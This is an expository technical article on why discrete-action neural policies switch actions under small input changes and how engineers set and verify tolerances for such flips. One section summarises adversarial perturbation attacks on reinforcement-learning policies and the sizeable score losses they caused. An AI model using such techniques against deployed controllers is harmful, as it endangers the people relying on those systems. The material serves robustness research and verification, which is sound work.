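# Sudden changes of action in discrete-action neural policies, and how to set and check a tolerance for them

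## Why a small change of input can switch the chosen action

A discrete-action neural policy is a neural network that picks one action from a finite list for each input. The input is a row of numbers, called features, that describe the current situation, and the output is a choice such as a video quality or an amount of radio bandwidth. Engineers usually train the network by reinforcement learning. A program lets the network control a real or simulated system, records a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward.

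A typical example is Pensieve, a video-streaming policy studied in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026). It has 25 input features, including recent throughput, download times and the amount of video in the playback buffer, and it picks one of six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second, for the next few seconds of video. Discrete actions are less common in robotics, where most current models output continuous values. But in *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a policy that chose the top-scoring of 512 ordered bins for each coordinate of a robot's movement succeeded in more task runs than the comparable one-pass continuous method.

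Measured inputs are never exact. Two readings of the same network link taken a moment apart may differ in the third decimal place, and the policy may pick different actions for them. A flip is a change in the chosen action caused by a small change in input. Some flips go unnoticed, while others move a controller from one end of its range to the other. Setting a tolerance requires knowing what causes flips and which ones training cannot remove.

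### From input to action

The network has one output per action, called the action's logit. Its meaning depends on the training method. In value-based methods such as Q-learning, the output for an action estimates the total future reward after taking it (the action value, or Q-value). In policy-gradient methods, a softmax turns the logits z into probabilities by dividing each e^z by the sum of e^z over all actions. During training, the program explores by sampling actions from those probabilities. Strictly, only the policy-gradient outputs are logits, but Zangooei and colleagues use the word for both. This section does too, because what follows applies to both.

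After deployment, the policy usually stops sampling its actions. Common practice in systems and networking, according to the same paper, is to take the most probable action every time, which makes the policy's behaviour reproducible. Policies from Q-learning work that way in any case. As Zangooei, Tahmasbi Arashloo and Boutaba (2023) point out in *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms*, softmax keeps the order of its inputs, so the most probable action also has the highest logit. An analyst can therefore drop the softmax and keep only the argmax, the operation that returns the action with the highest logit.

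Most of these policies use a ReLU network, which alternates two operations. One forms weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants. The other, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Both operations are continuous, so the whole network is too. Plotted against a single feature, each logit is a series of straight segments joined end to end. The change in every logit can be made as small as desired by making the change of input small enough.

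The action, however, cannot change gradually. Pensieve's list has no bitrate between 1,200 and 1,850 kilobits per second, so as the input varies, the choice either stays the same or jumps. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) observes that classifiers, networks that assign one of several labels by argmax, also have continuous scores but discrete labels. Most of the mathematics of flips comes from work on classifiers, and it applies here with "action" in place of "label".

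The margin at an input is the highest logit minus the second highest. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero, meaning that two actions tie for the highest logit. Along any continuous path of inputs, the action can change only at the boundary.

If the policy sampled its action instead of taking the argmax, the switch would be gradual. Near a boundary, the two leading actions have almost equal probabilities on either side, so a small change of input barely changes how often each is chosen. However, the same input would then lead to different actions on different occasions, which the argmax is meant to prevent.

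### Two routes to a flip

One cause is a near-tie between the two highest logits. A small change of input then shifts the logits slightly, but enough to reverse their order, so the action switches even though the logits before and after are almost identical. Every policy that uses more than one action has inputs like this, however slowly its logits vary with the input.

The other cause is that the logits change very fast in some part of the input space. Even a large margin there can disappear within the perturbation bound ε, the largest change that a test allows in any one feature.

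Near-ties seem to be common in policies that choose by action value. The margin between action values is called the action gap. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) studied the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard value-based method, on Atari games, where a policy typically picks a new action every four frames, or fifteen times a second. Each choice lasts so briefly that it seldom matters much to the final score, so the values of rival actions are close together. The paper's modified training rules markedly widened the gaps in an episode of Space Invaders. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) still reports a small average gap, 0.04, in one measurement, and concludes that minor changes to action values can quickly change the top action.

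Less direct evidence comes from *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), which reports that in a typical run of DQN on Atari, a single weight update changed the top action in about 10 percent of all states. The experiment changed the weights, not the inputs, so it does not measure flips. But one update is normally a small change, so if it switches the action in a tenth of the states, many of those states probably have top actions that are nearly tied.

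Zangooei and colleagues document a steep change in the logits of CMARS, a policy that allots blocks of radio resources to one group of users in a mobile network. Features were scaled to run from 0 to 1 and could each move by at most ε = 0.01. A verifier (a program that searches a whole region of inputs for violations of a property) found a state in which the policy chose 9 units, with a logit of 0.705. At a neighbouring input the policy chose 1 unit, and the logit for 9 units had fallen to −0.018. A fall of 0.723 while no feature moves by more than 0.01 means an average rate of at least 72 per unit of input, which is steep whatever the margin was at the first input.

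The size of a jump between actions does not show whether it came from a near-tie between logits or from logits that change steeply with the input. In a CMARS network with 30 actions, a perturbation of ε = 0.001 was enough to move the allocation from 3 units to 29. In an earlier and smaller network, from the 2023 paper by Zangooei and colleagues, an input change of 0.0001 moved the allocation by 16 units of 30. Both papers report the actions but not the logits. A near-tie seems the more likely cause in the second case, because closing a margin of even 0.1 over so short a distance would require the leading logit to fall and its rival to rise at a rate of 500 each per unit of input.

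Training can make the action scores change less steeply with the input, but it cannot eliminate near-ties between actions. It can only move them to other inputs or other pairs of actions. It therefore helps to find out whether steepness or a near-tie caused a given flip.

### A five-action example

Suppose a policy has five ordered actions, numbered 0 to 4, such as valve settings from shut to fully open. Its only input is a feature x between 0 and 1. The logits are z0 = 1 − x, z2 = c and z4 = x, where c is a constant. The logits z1 and z3 are always zero, so they are never the largest.

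| c | x | z0 | z2 | z4 | Margin | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.499 | 0.501 | 0.45 | 0.499 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.45 | 0.501 | 0.002 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.399 | 0.601 | 0.6 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.401 | 0.599 | 0.6 | 0.401 | 0.001 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.599 | 0.401 | 0.6 | 0.599 | 0.001 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.601 | 0.399 | 0.6 | 0.601 | 0.001 | 4 |

With c = 0.45, moving x from 0.499 to 0.501 changes each logit by at most 0.002, but it switches the valve from shut to fully open. The policy never chooses the half-open setting because one of the extremes always has a higher logit. Even where the logits for shut and fully open are equal, the half-open logit is 0.05 lower.

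If we raise c to 0.6, the policy chooses the half-open setting for every input between 0.4 and 0.6. Its action then changes from 0 to 2 at 0.4 and from 2 to 4 at 0.6. The logits that vary with the input keep the same values and slopes, but different actions now tie for the highest logit. The size of the jump at a boundary depends only on which actions tie there.

Action 2 is chosen on a band of width 2c − 1. When c is just above one half, this band is so narrow that a small change in x can cross both its boundaries. At c = 0.501, the band is 0.002 wide, so a change of 0.003 in x can switch the action from 0 to 4, even though crossing either boundary alone changes it by only two levels.

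A large jump at a boundary requires logits with more than one peak along the action order. In the example at x = 0.5 and c = 0.45, the logits are 0.5, 0, 0.45, 0, 0.5, so actions 0 and 4 tie for the highest. Suppose instead that the logits always have a single peak, meaning that any action between two others has a higher logit than the lower of those two. Then only neighbouring actions can tie for the highest logit. If actions 0 and 4 tied, every action between them would have a higher logit, which contradicts the assumption that theirs was the highest. For example, the policy zk = −|4x − k| has a single peak at the action nearest to 4x. As x increases, the chosen action moves up one level at a time, at x = 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875.

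Logits with a single peak can still change steeply with the input. Replacing 4x with 400(x − 0.495) leaves the logits with one peak and ties only between neighbouring actions, but the chosen action now runs through all five as x goes from 0.495 to 0.505.

An ordinary output layer does not force a single peak, since each action has its own output with its own weights. Training may encourage a single peak but does not guarantee one. Yi and colleagues found that adjacent bins of their robot policies acquired similar weights in the output layer, which would make neighbouring logits rise and fall together. One possible repair for a policy that jumps too far is an output layer that forces a single peak.

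### What a limit on the logits' rate of change guarantees

If steepness causes some flips, limiting it should prevent some of them. The usual limit is a Lipschitz bound, a number L such that no logit moves by more than Lε when no feature moves by more than ε. In the valve example, L is 1.

Suppose action i has the highest logit at some input, by a margin m. Within a distance ε of that input, the logit of i can fall by at most Lε and a rival's can rise by at most Lε, so the gap between them can shrink by at most 2Lε. If m exceeds 2Lε, i is guaranteed to remain the chosen action.

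Conversely, the action provably stays the same for any input change smaller than the margin divided by 2L, which is called the certified radius. Brau and colleagues give a general version in which the divisor depends on how the change is measured. It is 2L when the limit applies to each feature separately, as ε does, and √2·L when it applies to straight-line distance, with L defined to match. The step from logits to actions holds whatever causes the logits to change. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) covers changes caused by drift and error in the network itself, and has the same condition that a score change of size Λ can switch the top action only where the action gap is at most 2Λ.

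Only the ratio of the margin to L matters, because multiplying every logit by ten makes both ten times as large without changing which actions the policy chooses. A raw action gap of 0.04 is therefore hard to interpret. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* also reports the gap divided by the average action value, which removes the problem of scale but does not account for how fast the values change with the input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) distinguishes the logit margin, which is a difference of outputs, from the input margin, which is the distance to the decision boundary. A Lipschitz constant converts the logit margin into a lower limit for the input margin.

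The certified radius can be much smaller than the true distance to the boundary. At x = 0.3 and c = 0.45, the leading logit is 0.7 and the runner-up is z2 at 0.45, so the margin is 0.25 and the certified radius is 0.125. The boundary is at x = 0.5, which is 0.2 away. The certified radius is too small because the rule allows for z2 rising towards the leading logit, but z2 is constant. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reduces this gap by giving each logit its own constant K and requiring the leading logit to exceed each rival by more than ε times the sum of their two constants. Here K is 1 for z0 and z4 and 0 for z2. The lead of 0.25 over z2 therefore certifies a radius of 0.25, and the lead of 0.4 over z4 certifies a radius of 0.2. The smaller of the two is the true distance.

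L is hard to determine for a real network. Every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has such a constant, but training does not compute it. A quick estimate multiplies the constants of the individual layers, but Brau and colleagues call the result overly pessimistic. For example, suppose two hidden neurons both compute ReLU(x) and the output subtracts one from the other. The output is always zero, so the network's true constant is zero. But the first layer has constant 1, and the second has constant 2 because it can turn two opposite changes into one of double size. The estimate is therefore 2, since multiplying the layer constants ignores the cancellation.

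Even an exact value of L would not always help, because the steepest place in the input space determines L for the whole space. In the CMARS case, if L is at least 72, then at ε = 0.01 the simple rule needs a margin above 1.4, about twice the winning logit of 0.705 in that state. A bound that covers only the neighbourhood of one input can be much smaller, but it requires a new calculation for every input.

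When the margin is below 2Lε, the rule no longer guarantees that the action will stay the same, and the margin and L don't determine how far it would jump if it changed. The two versions of the valve policy have the same L and equally thin margins near their boundaries, but one jumps four levels and the other jumps two. The full list of logits is more informative, because only an action whose logit is within 2Lε of the top one can take over. At x = 0.499, c = 0.45 and ε = 0.002, the only candidates are actions 0 and 4, so the list shows that any change would be a four-level jump, which can't be determined from the margin alone.

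### Why zero tolerance leaves only a constant policy

If the operating region, the set of inputs over which the property has to hold, is connected, then only a policy that takes the same action everywhere in the region can meet a specification that the action never change under a perturbation of up to ε. A region is connected if a continuous path inside it joins any two of its inputs. A box with a lower and an upper limit for each feature is connected.

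Suppose a policy takes action A at input a and a different action B at input b, and a path inside the region joins a to b. We can choose finitely many points along the path, from a to b, so that no feature changes by as much as ε between consecutive points. On a straight line between two inputs with features scaled from 0 to 1, and ε = 0.01, 101 steps are enough. If no step changed the action, the policy would take action A at every point, including b. Since it takes action B at b, at least one step changes the action. The two ends of that step are neighbours within ε with different actions, which is a counterexample to the specification.

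The argument does not depend on the policy being a neural network, or even on the logits being continuous. A lookup table and a thermostat fail the same specification. Shrinking ε does not help, because it only adds steps to the walk. A constant policy passes trivially but is useless, as Zangooei and colleagues remark. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018), which rewards a network during training for keeping its margins wide relative to L, warns that constant functions can become the optimal solution.

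Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove the same result for classifiers along a straight line. Their example has one feature and two labels, with the switch at about 0.6946. The classifier looks stable under every change smaller than 0.0054 when tested at the training inputs, the nearest of which is 0.7, but at 0.6946 even the smallest change can switch the label. They conclude that nobody can certify the robustness of a classifier that uses more than one label. That conclusion is too strong, because the guarantee at 0.7 still holds. No fixed ε works at every input, but if the radius can vary with the input, every input with a positive margin has a positive radius, as the division by 2L already showed.

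Others have dealt with the same obstacle by changing the specification. In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) observe that requiring equal outputs within every small ball of inputs forces the output to be the same everywhere. They therefore limit how much the scores can change, or use special rules near the boundary. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) require stability only where the network's confidence is high.

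A policy can also choose different actions without a small change of input causing the switch if the input space consists of separate pieces. For example, if a feature takes only whole-number values and ε is less than 1, no permitted step leads from one value to the next, so the policy may choose different actions at neighbouring values.

When the actions have an order, a milder remedy is to accept a change of one level. The proof then fails because it relies on the fact that if each point has the same action as the one before it, the last has the same action as the first. Steps of at most one level can instead add up to a larger change. The walk may go from 0 to 1, later from 1 to 2, and eventually reach 4, with every step acceptable. Some step must still change the action, but that change need not be a violation.

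The argument still gives a spacing requirement. If a step of at most ε can change the action by at most one level, three such steps cannot lead from action 0 to action 4, so in a box-shaped region any input with action 0 must lie more than 3ε from any input with action 4. The policy with the single gentle peak meets this one-level rule for every ε below 0.25, the width of its middle bands. The valve policy with c = 0.6 breaks this rule at x = 0.4 however small ε is, and passes only if the rule is relaxed to allow changes of two levels and ε is below 0.2. With c = 0.45, it passes only if the rule allows changes of four levels, which includes every possible change among five actions.

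## Deciding whether a change of action is dangerous

Almost any useful policy has flips, so finding one does not show that the policy is unsafe. To judge whether a flip is dangerous, an analyst needs to know what each of the two actions leads to, whether the flip can repeat, and whether someone can cause it on purpose.

To decide whether a change of action is dangerous, the analyst starts from a counterexample and treats one of its two inputs as the true state and the other as a slightly wrong reading of it. The analyst then runs a simulator twice from the true state, first with the action the policy chooses on the exact reading, then with the action it chooses on the wrong one. After that first action, the policy receives exact readings in both runs, so the difference in total reward is the effect of a single change of action. An average reward can hide a rare crash, so the analyst also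 checks whether either run enters a forbidden state, such as a collision. In a third run, the policy receives wrong readings at every step, which shows the effect of repeated errors. Finally, the analyst considers where the readings come from and who could alter them.

The network's scores cannot replace these runs. Policy-gradient logits do not estimate value, so two actions with similar logits can have very different values. Q-values do estimate value, but they may be wrong, and the estimate is for a policy that acts on correct readings from the next step onwards.

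### A vehicle that hits an obstacle it could have passed on either side

*Hysteresis-Based RL* (de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) gives an example in which that assumption fails. A vehicle moves forward at a constant speed of 1 and steers by choosing a sideways speed of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Its forward position x runs from 0 to 3 and its sideways position y from −1.5 to 1.5. An obstacle stands between the start and the target, which is at x = 3, y = 0. The reward is the same at y and −y, so neither side is better. Deep Q-learning produced a policy that, roughly, steers left past the obstacle when y is positive and right when y is negative.

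The simulation then added noise of magnitude 0.1 to the measured y. The vehicle passed on the left when it started at y = 0.15, passed on the right when it started at y = −0.15, and crashed when it started at y = 0. Noise of 0.1 cannot change the sign of the reading at 0.15, but it can near 0. A vehicle slightly to the left of the centre line then appears to be on the right and steers right, and once it has crossed the line, the opposite error can send it back. The left and right commands cancel, so the vehicle drives straight ahead.

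Early on, either choice is safe. Suppose the vehicle is a point and the obstacle's front is at x = 1 and reaches 0.3 to either side. The vehicle can move sideways only as fast as it moves forward, so from the centre line it must start moving to one side by x = 0.7. Well before that point, a flip does almost no harm because the vehicle can still pass on the other side. At x = 0.7, a single flip causes a crash. Repeated flips that are each nearly harmless carry the vehicle to that point, so an analyst who tested only one flip near the start would pass this policy.

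De Priester and colleagues use the term critical points for places where a small change of state sends trajectories in opposite directions. In this task, these points lie around x = 0.4 on the centre line. The researchers note that arbitrarily small noise can cause the crash. A measurement error can produce a wrong choice if it exceeds the vehicle's distance from the decision boundary, and that distance can be arbitrarily small. The wrong choice then steers the vehicle back towards the boundary, where an equally small error can cause another wrong choice. Reducing the noise narrows the band in which this happens but does not eliminate it.

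That argument assumes that the policy chooses actions continuously. A real controller holds each action for a short interval, during which the vehicle moves sideways by some step s. Noise smaller than s/2 cannot keep the vehicle at the boundary, because one step takes the vehicle more than s/2 away and every later reading has the correct sign. At full steering, noise of 0.1 can therefore keep the vehicle at the boundary only if the controller chooses an action at least once every 0.2 units of time. Choosing more often makes the steps shorter, so even smaller noise is enough.

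The pattern of the noise also affects whether the vehicle moves away from the boundary. Independent random errors tend to let it do so, since each step to one side makes the next reading more likely to fall on that side, though this may happen too late to avoid a crash. Errors that always point the wrong way keep it at the boundary. The published runs show that a crash can happen but do not measure how often. The paper's remedy is hysteresis, which makes the policy keep to one side until the readings have moved well past the boundary.

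The task requires the large jump from left to right, so the size of the jump is not the problem. The action halfway between left and right is to drive straight on. A policy that changed its steering by only one level at a time would have to choose that action in some band between the two sides, and a vehicle that stayed in that band would hit the obstacle even without noise. A finer list of actions does not help either. In the paper's other example, a point moves round a circle towards a target under a control that can take any value from −1 to 1. With noise of 0.1, the point gets stuck on the side opposite the target, where clockwise and anticlockwise are equally good.

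### Flips that do no harm

Consider a cart with a pole hinged on top, and a policy with two actions, a push to the left and an equal push to the right. The policy has no action for leaving the cart alone, so it can keep the pole upright only by alternating. The opposite pushes cancel, as the vehicle's opposite choices do in front of the obstacle, but here the task requires them to cancel. Each push returns the pole towards the upright position, and the policy switches pushes close to that position. The vehicle's correct choices instead lead away from the boundary between them, and staying at that boundary ends in a crash. A quick check on a repeated flip is therefore whether the system could safely remain at the boundary.

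Other flips are harmless because the two actions are worth almost the same. In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to return a ball. While the ball is far away, a policy can jerk the paddle left and right without harm because there is time to bring it back. The same flip just before the ball arrives can lose the point. The analyst therefore has to compare the two actions in the state where the flip occurs. If switching itself does harm, such as wearing out a valve, the comparison should include that too.

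There is no list of correct actions to check a policy against, and a changed action isn't necessarily worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) therefore defines harm by lost reward. Its measure, called impact, is the drop in score divided by the difference between the policy's normal score and the score from taking the worst action in every state. An impact of 0 means the policy lost no reward, and 1 means it scored as low as it would by always taking the worst action.

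She trained value-based policies on six Atari games and, in each state, shifted the input in a direction computed to reach a nearby decision boundary. With one method of computing the direction, the impact was 1.0 in Pong, a total loss of performance, but only 0.038 in James Bond, the same as for random noise of equal size. Counting flips can even rank a good policy as more dangerous than a bad one. A good balancing policy may flip at almost every step, while the policy of the vehicle that crashes has essentially one boundary, which most of its trajectories never come near.

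### One decision and a whole trajectory

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of property. A step-wise property concerns a single decision and requires that the policy never choose an unsafe action for any input in a given set. The survey's example is a robot with the actions forward, left and right. When an obstacle is directly ahead, the robot must never choose forward, whatever the sensor noise within a given bound. A multi-step property concerns the closed loop, in which the policy and environment run together and each action affects the next input. For the same robot, it requires that no trajectory from a given set of starting states reaches a collision.

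The obstacle example shows that the step-wise property does not imply the closed-loop one. A policy that steers hard left or hard right at every input in front of the obstacle satisfies the rule against driving forward, with or without noise. It can still hit the obstacle by alternating, because the rule allows both actions and does not require the policy to repeat one. The closed-loop property does not imply the step-wise one either, since a balancing policy violates any rule against flips and keeps the pole up. The CMARS counterexamples, in which a slight change of input moved a radio allocation by many units, are also findings about single decisions, and whether such a change harms anyone depends on what the network does next.

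A less artificial case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues one of five advisories: strong left, weak left, no turn, weak right or strong right. Engineers compressed its large rule table into 45 small neural networks, which became a standard test for verifiers. Most of that work checked properties of single steps, such as whether the system commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked for collisions instead. They divided all possible collision states into small sets and worked backwards, second by second, to find which earlier states could have led to them under the networks' advisories.

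The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, even though it assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder flying in a straight line. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the advisories turned it back. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder wrapped from −π to π. Both values mean that the intruder is directly behind, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause.

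A tolerance test would have missed that flip because the two inputs differ by 2π in one feature, far more than any sensible ε, although the aircraft had barely moved relative to each other. If a feature wraps round, the specification has to define the two ends of its range as adjacent.

A guarantee about trajectories, rather than single decisions, requires a model of the environment. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) provides such a guarantee for systems with approximately linear dynamics. First, a verifier proves that the control signal stays within certain limits as long as the measurements stay within theirs. A separate calculation then shows that if the control signal stays within its limits, the measurements cannot leave theirs, even with a disturbance of up to a given size at every step. Together,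 the two results prove that a system that starts within these limits stays within them forever. Because the proof limits only the range of the control signal, it allows any number of flips and does not need a continuous policy.

Closed-loop methods need an environment model that is correct or whose error has a known bound. Marzari and colleagues describe step-wise checking as the most mature branch of the field and report that the difficulty of modelling dynamics over long horizons still limits how far closed-loop methods scale. An analyst will often have a proof about single decisions but only simulations of the closed loop, and simulations can miss rare failures. Bak and Tran simulated random encounters in which the two aircraft's altitudes were converging, and found an average of 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million runs in a system that their search had already shown to be unsafe.

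### Why a bound on lost reward says little about an argmax policy

It would be convenient to convert a limit on flips directly into a limit on lost reward. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) proves a bound of this kind. Future rewards count less by a discount factor γ per step, and the return is the discounted total. Suppose that an adversary may replace each observation by any other within a permitted neighbourhood. Then the return falls by at most α·D, where

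α = 2·[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·max|R|.

Here max|R| is the largest absolute value of any single reward. D is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at any true state and those at any permitted false reading of that state. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all actions.

For a policy that samples its actions, D can be small. If a perturbation moves the probabilities of two actions from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.51 and 0.49, the distance is 0.01. An argmax policy puts probability 1 on a single action, so the distance is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes, whether to a neighbouring action or from one end of the range to the other. D is the largest distance at any state, so one possible flip anywhere makes it 1, and every useful policy on a connected region has such a flip.

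When D = 1, the bound is uninformative. At γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 times max|R|, but no adversary can lower the return by more than 200 times max|R|. This is because the discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the return always lies between −100 and 100 times max|R|. A different discount factor does not help, because α is never below the greatest possible loss, 2·max|R|/(1 − γ), for any γ from 0 up to 1. Even for a sampling policy at γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.01. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) still uses the same distance to study the effect of removing weights from a network.

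A bound that suits argmax policies measures the value lost when the action flips. Let g be the most return the policy can lose by taking one wrong action that a perturbation could trigger, then acting correctly afterwards. If the adversary interferes at every step, the total loss is at most g + γg + γ²g + … = g/(1 − γ), which is 100g at γ = 0.99. Unlike D, g is small when the two actions at every boundary are worth almost the same.

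However, g must cover every state that the perturbed trajectory can reach. In the obstacle example, one flip loses very little near the start, but at the last point where the vehicle can still turn away, it loses the whole value of reaching the target. The bound then correctly allows for a crash. The calculation also requires the true action values under the deployed policy, which the network's Q-values only estimate.

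### Flips that someone provokes

An adversary can choose the worst direction in which to change an input, which random noise rarely hits. Research on such attacks began with image classifiers. *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on a testing tool for reinforcement-learning policies, reports that Huang and colleagues extended it to policies in 2017. Unlike a classifier's training images, a policy's inputs are not labelled with the correct output, so the attack treats the action the policy ranks highest as correct and looks for a small change of input that moves the policy away from it.

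Early experiments found large effects on game-playing policies. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, the attacker could change each pixel by 1/255 of the brightness range. A standard deep Q-network's score fell from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst, in Pong, and from 34 to 0 in Freeway. Korkmaz later found that an attacker doesn't need to compute a new perturbation for each state. With one of her two methods, a single direction computed from one random state and applied throughout a different episode had an impact between 0.52 and 1.0 across her six games. Random noise of the same size had an impact below 0.08 in all six.

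The same gap appears in simulated robots. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained policies for four walking and running tasks and measured the return without perturbation, with random noise, and under five kinds of deliberate perturbation. The table gives the mean returns of the policies with standard training, and its last column gives the return under the most damaging attack on each policy.

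| Task | ε | No perturbation | Random noise | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 | 2,923 | 79 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,662 | 4,628 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 | 4,463 | −213 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 | 5,329 | −3,107 |

Random noise reduced the return by 1 to 12 percent, and the worst attack reduced it by more than 90 percent in every task. These policies output continuous values, so the losses did not come from an argmax, and the figures cannot replace a test of a discrete-action policy. They show that passing a test with random noise is very little evidence that a policy can withstand an adversary. Training against attacks raised the worst results to between 1,001 and 1,648, but it reduced the return in undisturbed runs by 32 to 72 percent.

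Attack methods also improve. In *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a new attack on three robot navigation tasks. On average, it lowered the reward by 22 percent more than the best earlier attack. Because a stronger attack may lower a policy's score further, the score under any one attack is only an upper limit on the score under the worst perturbation.

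Part of this damage is avoidable in principle. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, cites an early theoretical result that under the worst perturbations there may be no policy that is best in every state. Li and colleagues consider only perturbations that leave the optimal action unchanged. Under that condition, some policy is optimal both with and without the adversary. If the best action is the same at both inputs, a harmful flip is therefore a fault of the trained network, and better training could remove it. The condition fails near the centre line in front of the obstacle, because the best action there changes from left to right.

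A policy that withstands every perturbation up to ε may still be open to other manipulation. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied policies that act on camera or game images. The best current defences withstood bounded noise even when the bound was large, but realistic images of a different situation still cut the return by more than 50 percent in various environments. Such changes to pixel values are not small, so a tolerance defined by ε does not cover them. If an adversary could replace the whole image, the protection has to come from securing the sensor and its connection to the policy.

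## Setting a tolerance when the actions have an order

Bitrates, blocks of radio resources and drug doses run from low to high, so an engineer can count how many levels apart two actions are. A tolerance for a policy that chooses among such actions limits how many levels the action may move when the input changes slightly. It has to allow the small flips that every useful policy has but rule out those large enough to do harm.

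### Comparing a policy with itself

Zangooei and colleagues give the rule a general form. Let π(x) be the action that the policy chooses at input x, and let s be a small shift of that input. For every x in the operating region and every allowed s,

f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d.

The function f turns the two actions into one number, and d is the largest number the rule accepts. Each feature has its own lower and upper limit for the shift. The rule only compares the policy's own actions with each other, so nobody has to know the best action for any input.

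In the robustness version, every feature may shift by up to ε in either direction, and f is the absolute difference between the two actions. For Pensieve, the video-streaming policy with six bitrates, a limit of one level allows small errors in throughput, download times and the other features to move the choice from 1,200 to 1,850 kilobits per second (kbps), but not to 2,850.

In the monotonicity version, only one feature changes, and only in one direction. The function f is a signed difference, so only a change of action in the wrong direction counts. For example, if the measured throughput rises and nothing else changes, Pensieve should not pick a lower bitrate. The specification should therefore limit the fall in bitrate, π(x) − π(x + s). The published formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would limit the rise, although the researchers describe a limit on the fall in their text.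 An engineer can catch this kind of error by testing the finished specification on a made-up pair of actions that should fail.

The features that do not shift must be equal in the two inputs. Boetius and Leue define monotonicity for any two inputs where the chosen feature is at least as high in the second as in the first, with no condition on the other features. Two inputs with the same value of that feature meet this condition whichever comes first, so their outputs must be equal. Read literally, the definition means the output can depend only on that feature.

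Neither monotonicity nor robustness implies the other. A policy that jumps from 300 to 4,300 kbps when throughput rises slightly is monotone but not robust. A policy that drops one level as throughput rises can meet a one-level robustness limit, but it violates strict monotonicity.

Strict monotonicity (d = 0) is a realistic requirement, unlike zero tolerance for any change of action. If no small rise in throughput lowers the bitrate, no large rise does either, because a large rise is a chain of small ones. Zangooei and colleagues allow d to be above zero so that small valid fluctuations do not count as violations, but the drops allowed at each small rise can then add up. With ε = 0.01 and drops of up to two levels allowed, throughput could rise by 0.03 in three steps while the bitrate fell from 4,300 to 1,850, then to 750 and finally to 300 kbps.

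### The operating region and the size of the shift

The operating region should contain every input that the policy can receive in use and few others. It is usually a box, and if the features include a history of measurements, the box also contains sequences that rarely or never occur. A proof over the box still covers the real sequences, but a counterexample may be a sequence that never occurs. Zangooei and colleagues suggest excluding such sequences by tightening the limits of the box.

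They also describe excluding histories by their trend. Suppose a policy sets a sending rate from its last several bandwidth readings. A lower reading should normally lower the rate, but after a steady rise, the policy may reasonably ignore one low reading. The engineer can exclude histories with such a rise from the rule.

A region can also be too small. In some of the Pensieve checks, every feature stayed within the middle 60 percent of its range. Six features were fixed because they record which bitrates are available, and every bitrate was available. The other nineteen could vary, so the smaller box has 0.6¹⁹ of the full volume, or about 0.006 percent. This is not the share of real inputs it covers, because real inputs are not spread evenly through the volume. But the box leaves out nearly empty buffers and very low throughput, where a bitrate that is too high does the most harm.

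An input x can lie inside the region while the shifted input x + s lies outside it, so the edge needs its own rule. Boetius and Leue move the shifted input back to the nearest point in the region. This is right if the edge is a physical limit, since a packet-loss rate of −0.005 cannot occur. But if the engineer chose the edge for convenience, a real reading can cross it. It is therefore better to clip the shifted input to the feature's physical range, even if the region is smaller.

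The next choice is ε, which Zangooei and colleagues set to 0.01 in all their main checks without deriving it from measured noise. To derive it, an engineer can hold the system steady, record repeated readings of each feature and divide their spread by the feature's range. Suppose that throughput runs from 0 to 6,000 kbps with errors of up to 120 kbps, and the buffer runs from 0 to 60 seconds with errors of up to 0.06 seconds. The limits are then 0.02 for throughput and 0.001 for the buffer. A shared ε of 0.02 would also test the policy against buffer errors of 1.2 seconds, which never happen, and the policy might fail because of them.

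Those limits apply to the difference between the true state and one reading of it. Two readings of the same state can err in opposite directions, so they can differ by twice as much. If the concern is an action that flickers from one decision to the next while the true state stays the same, ε has to be twice the limit.

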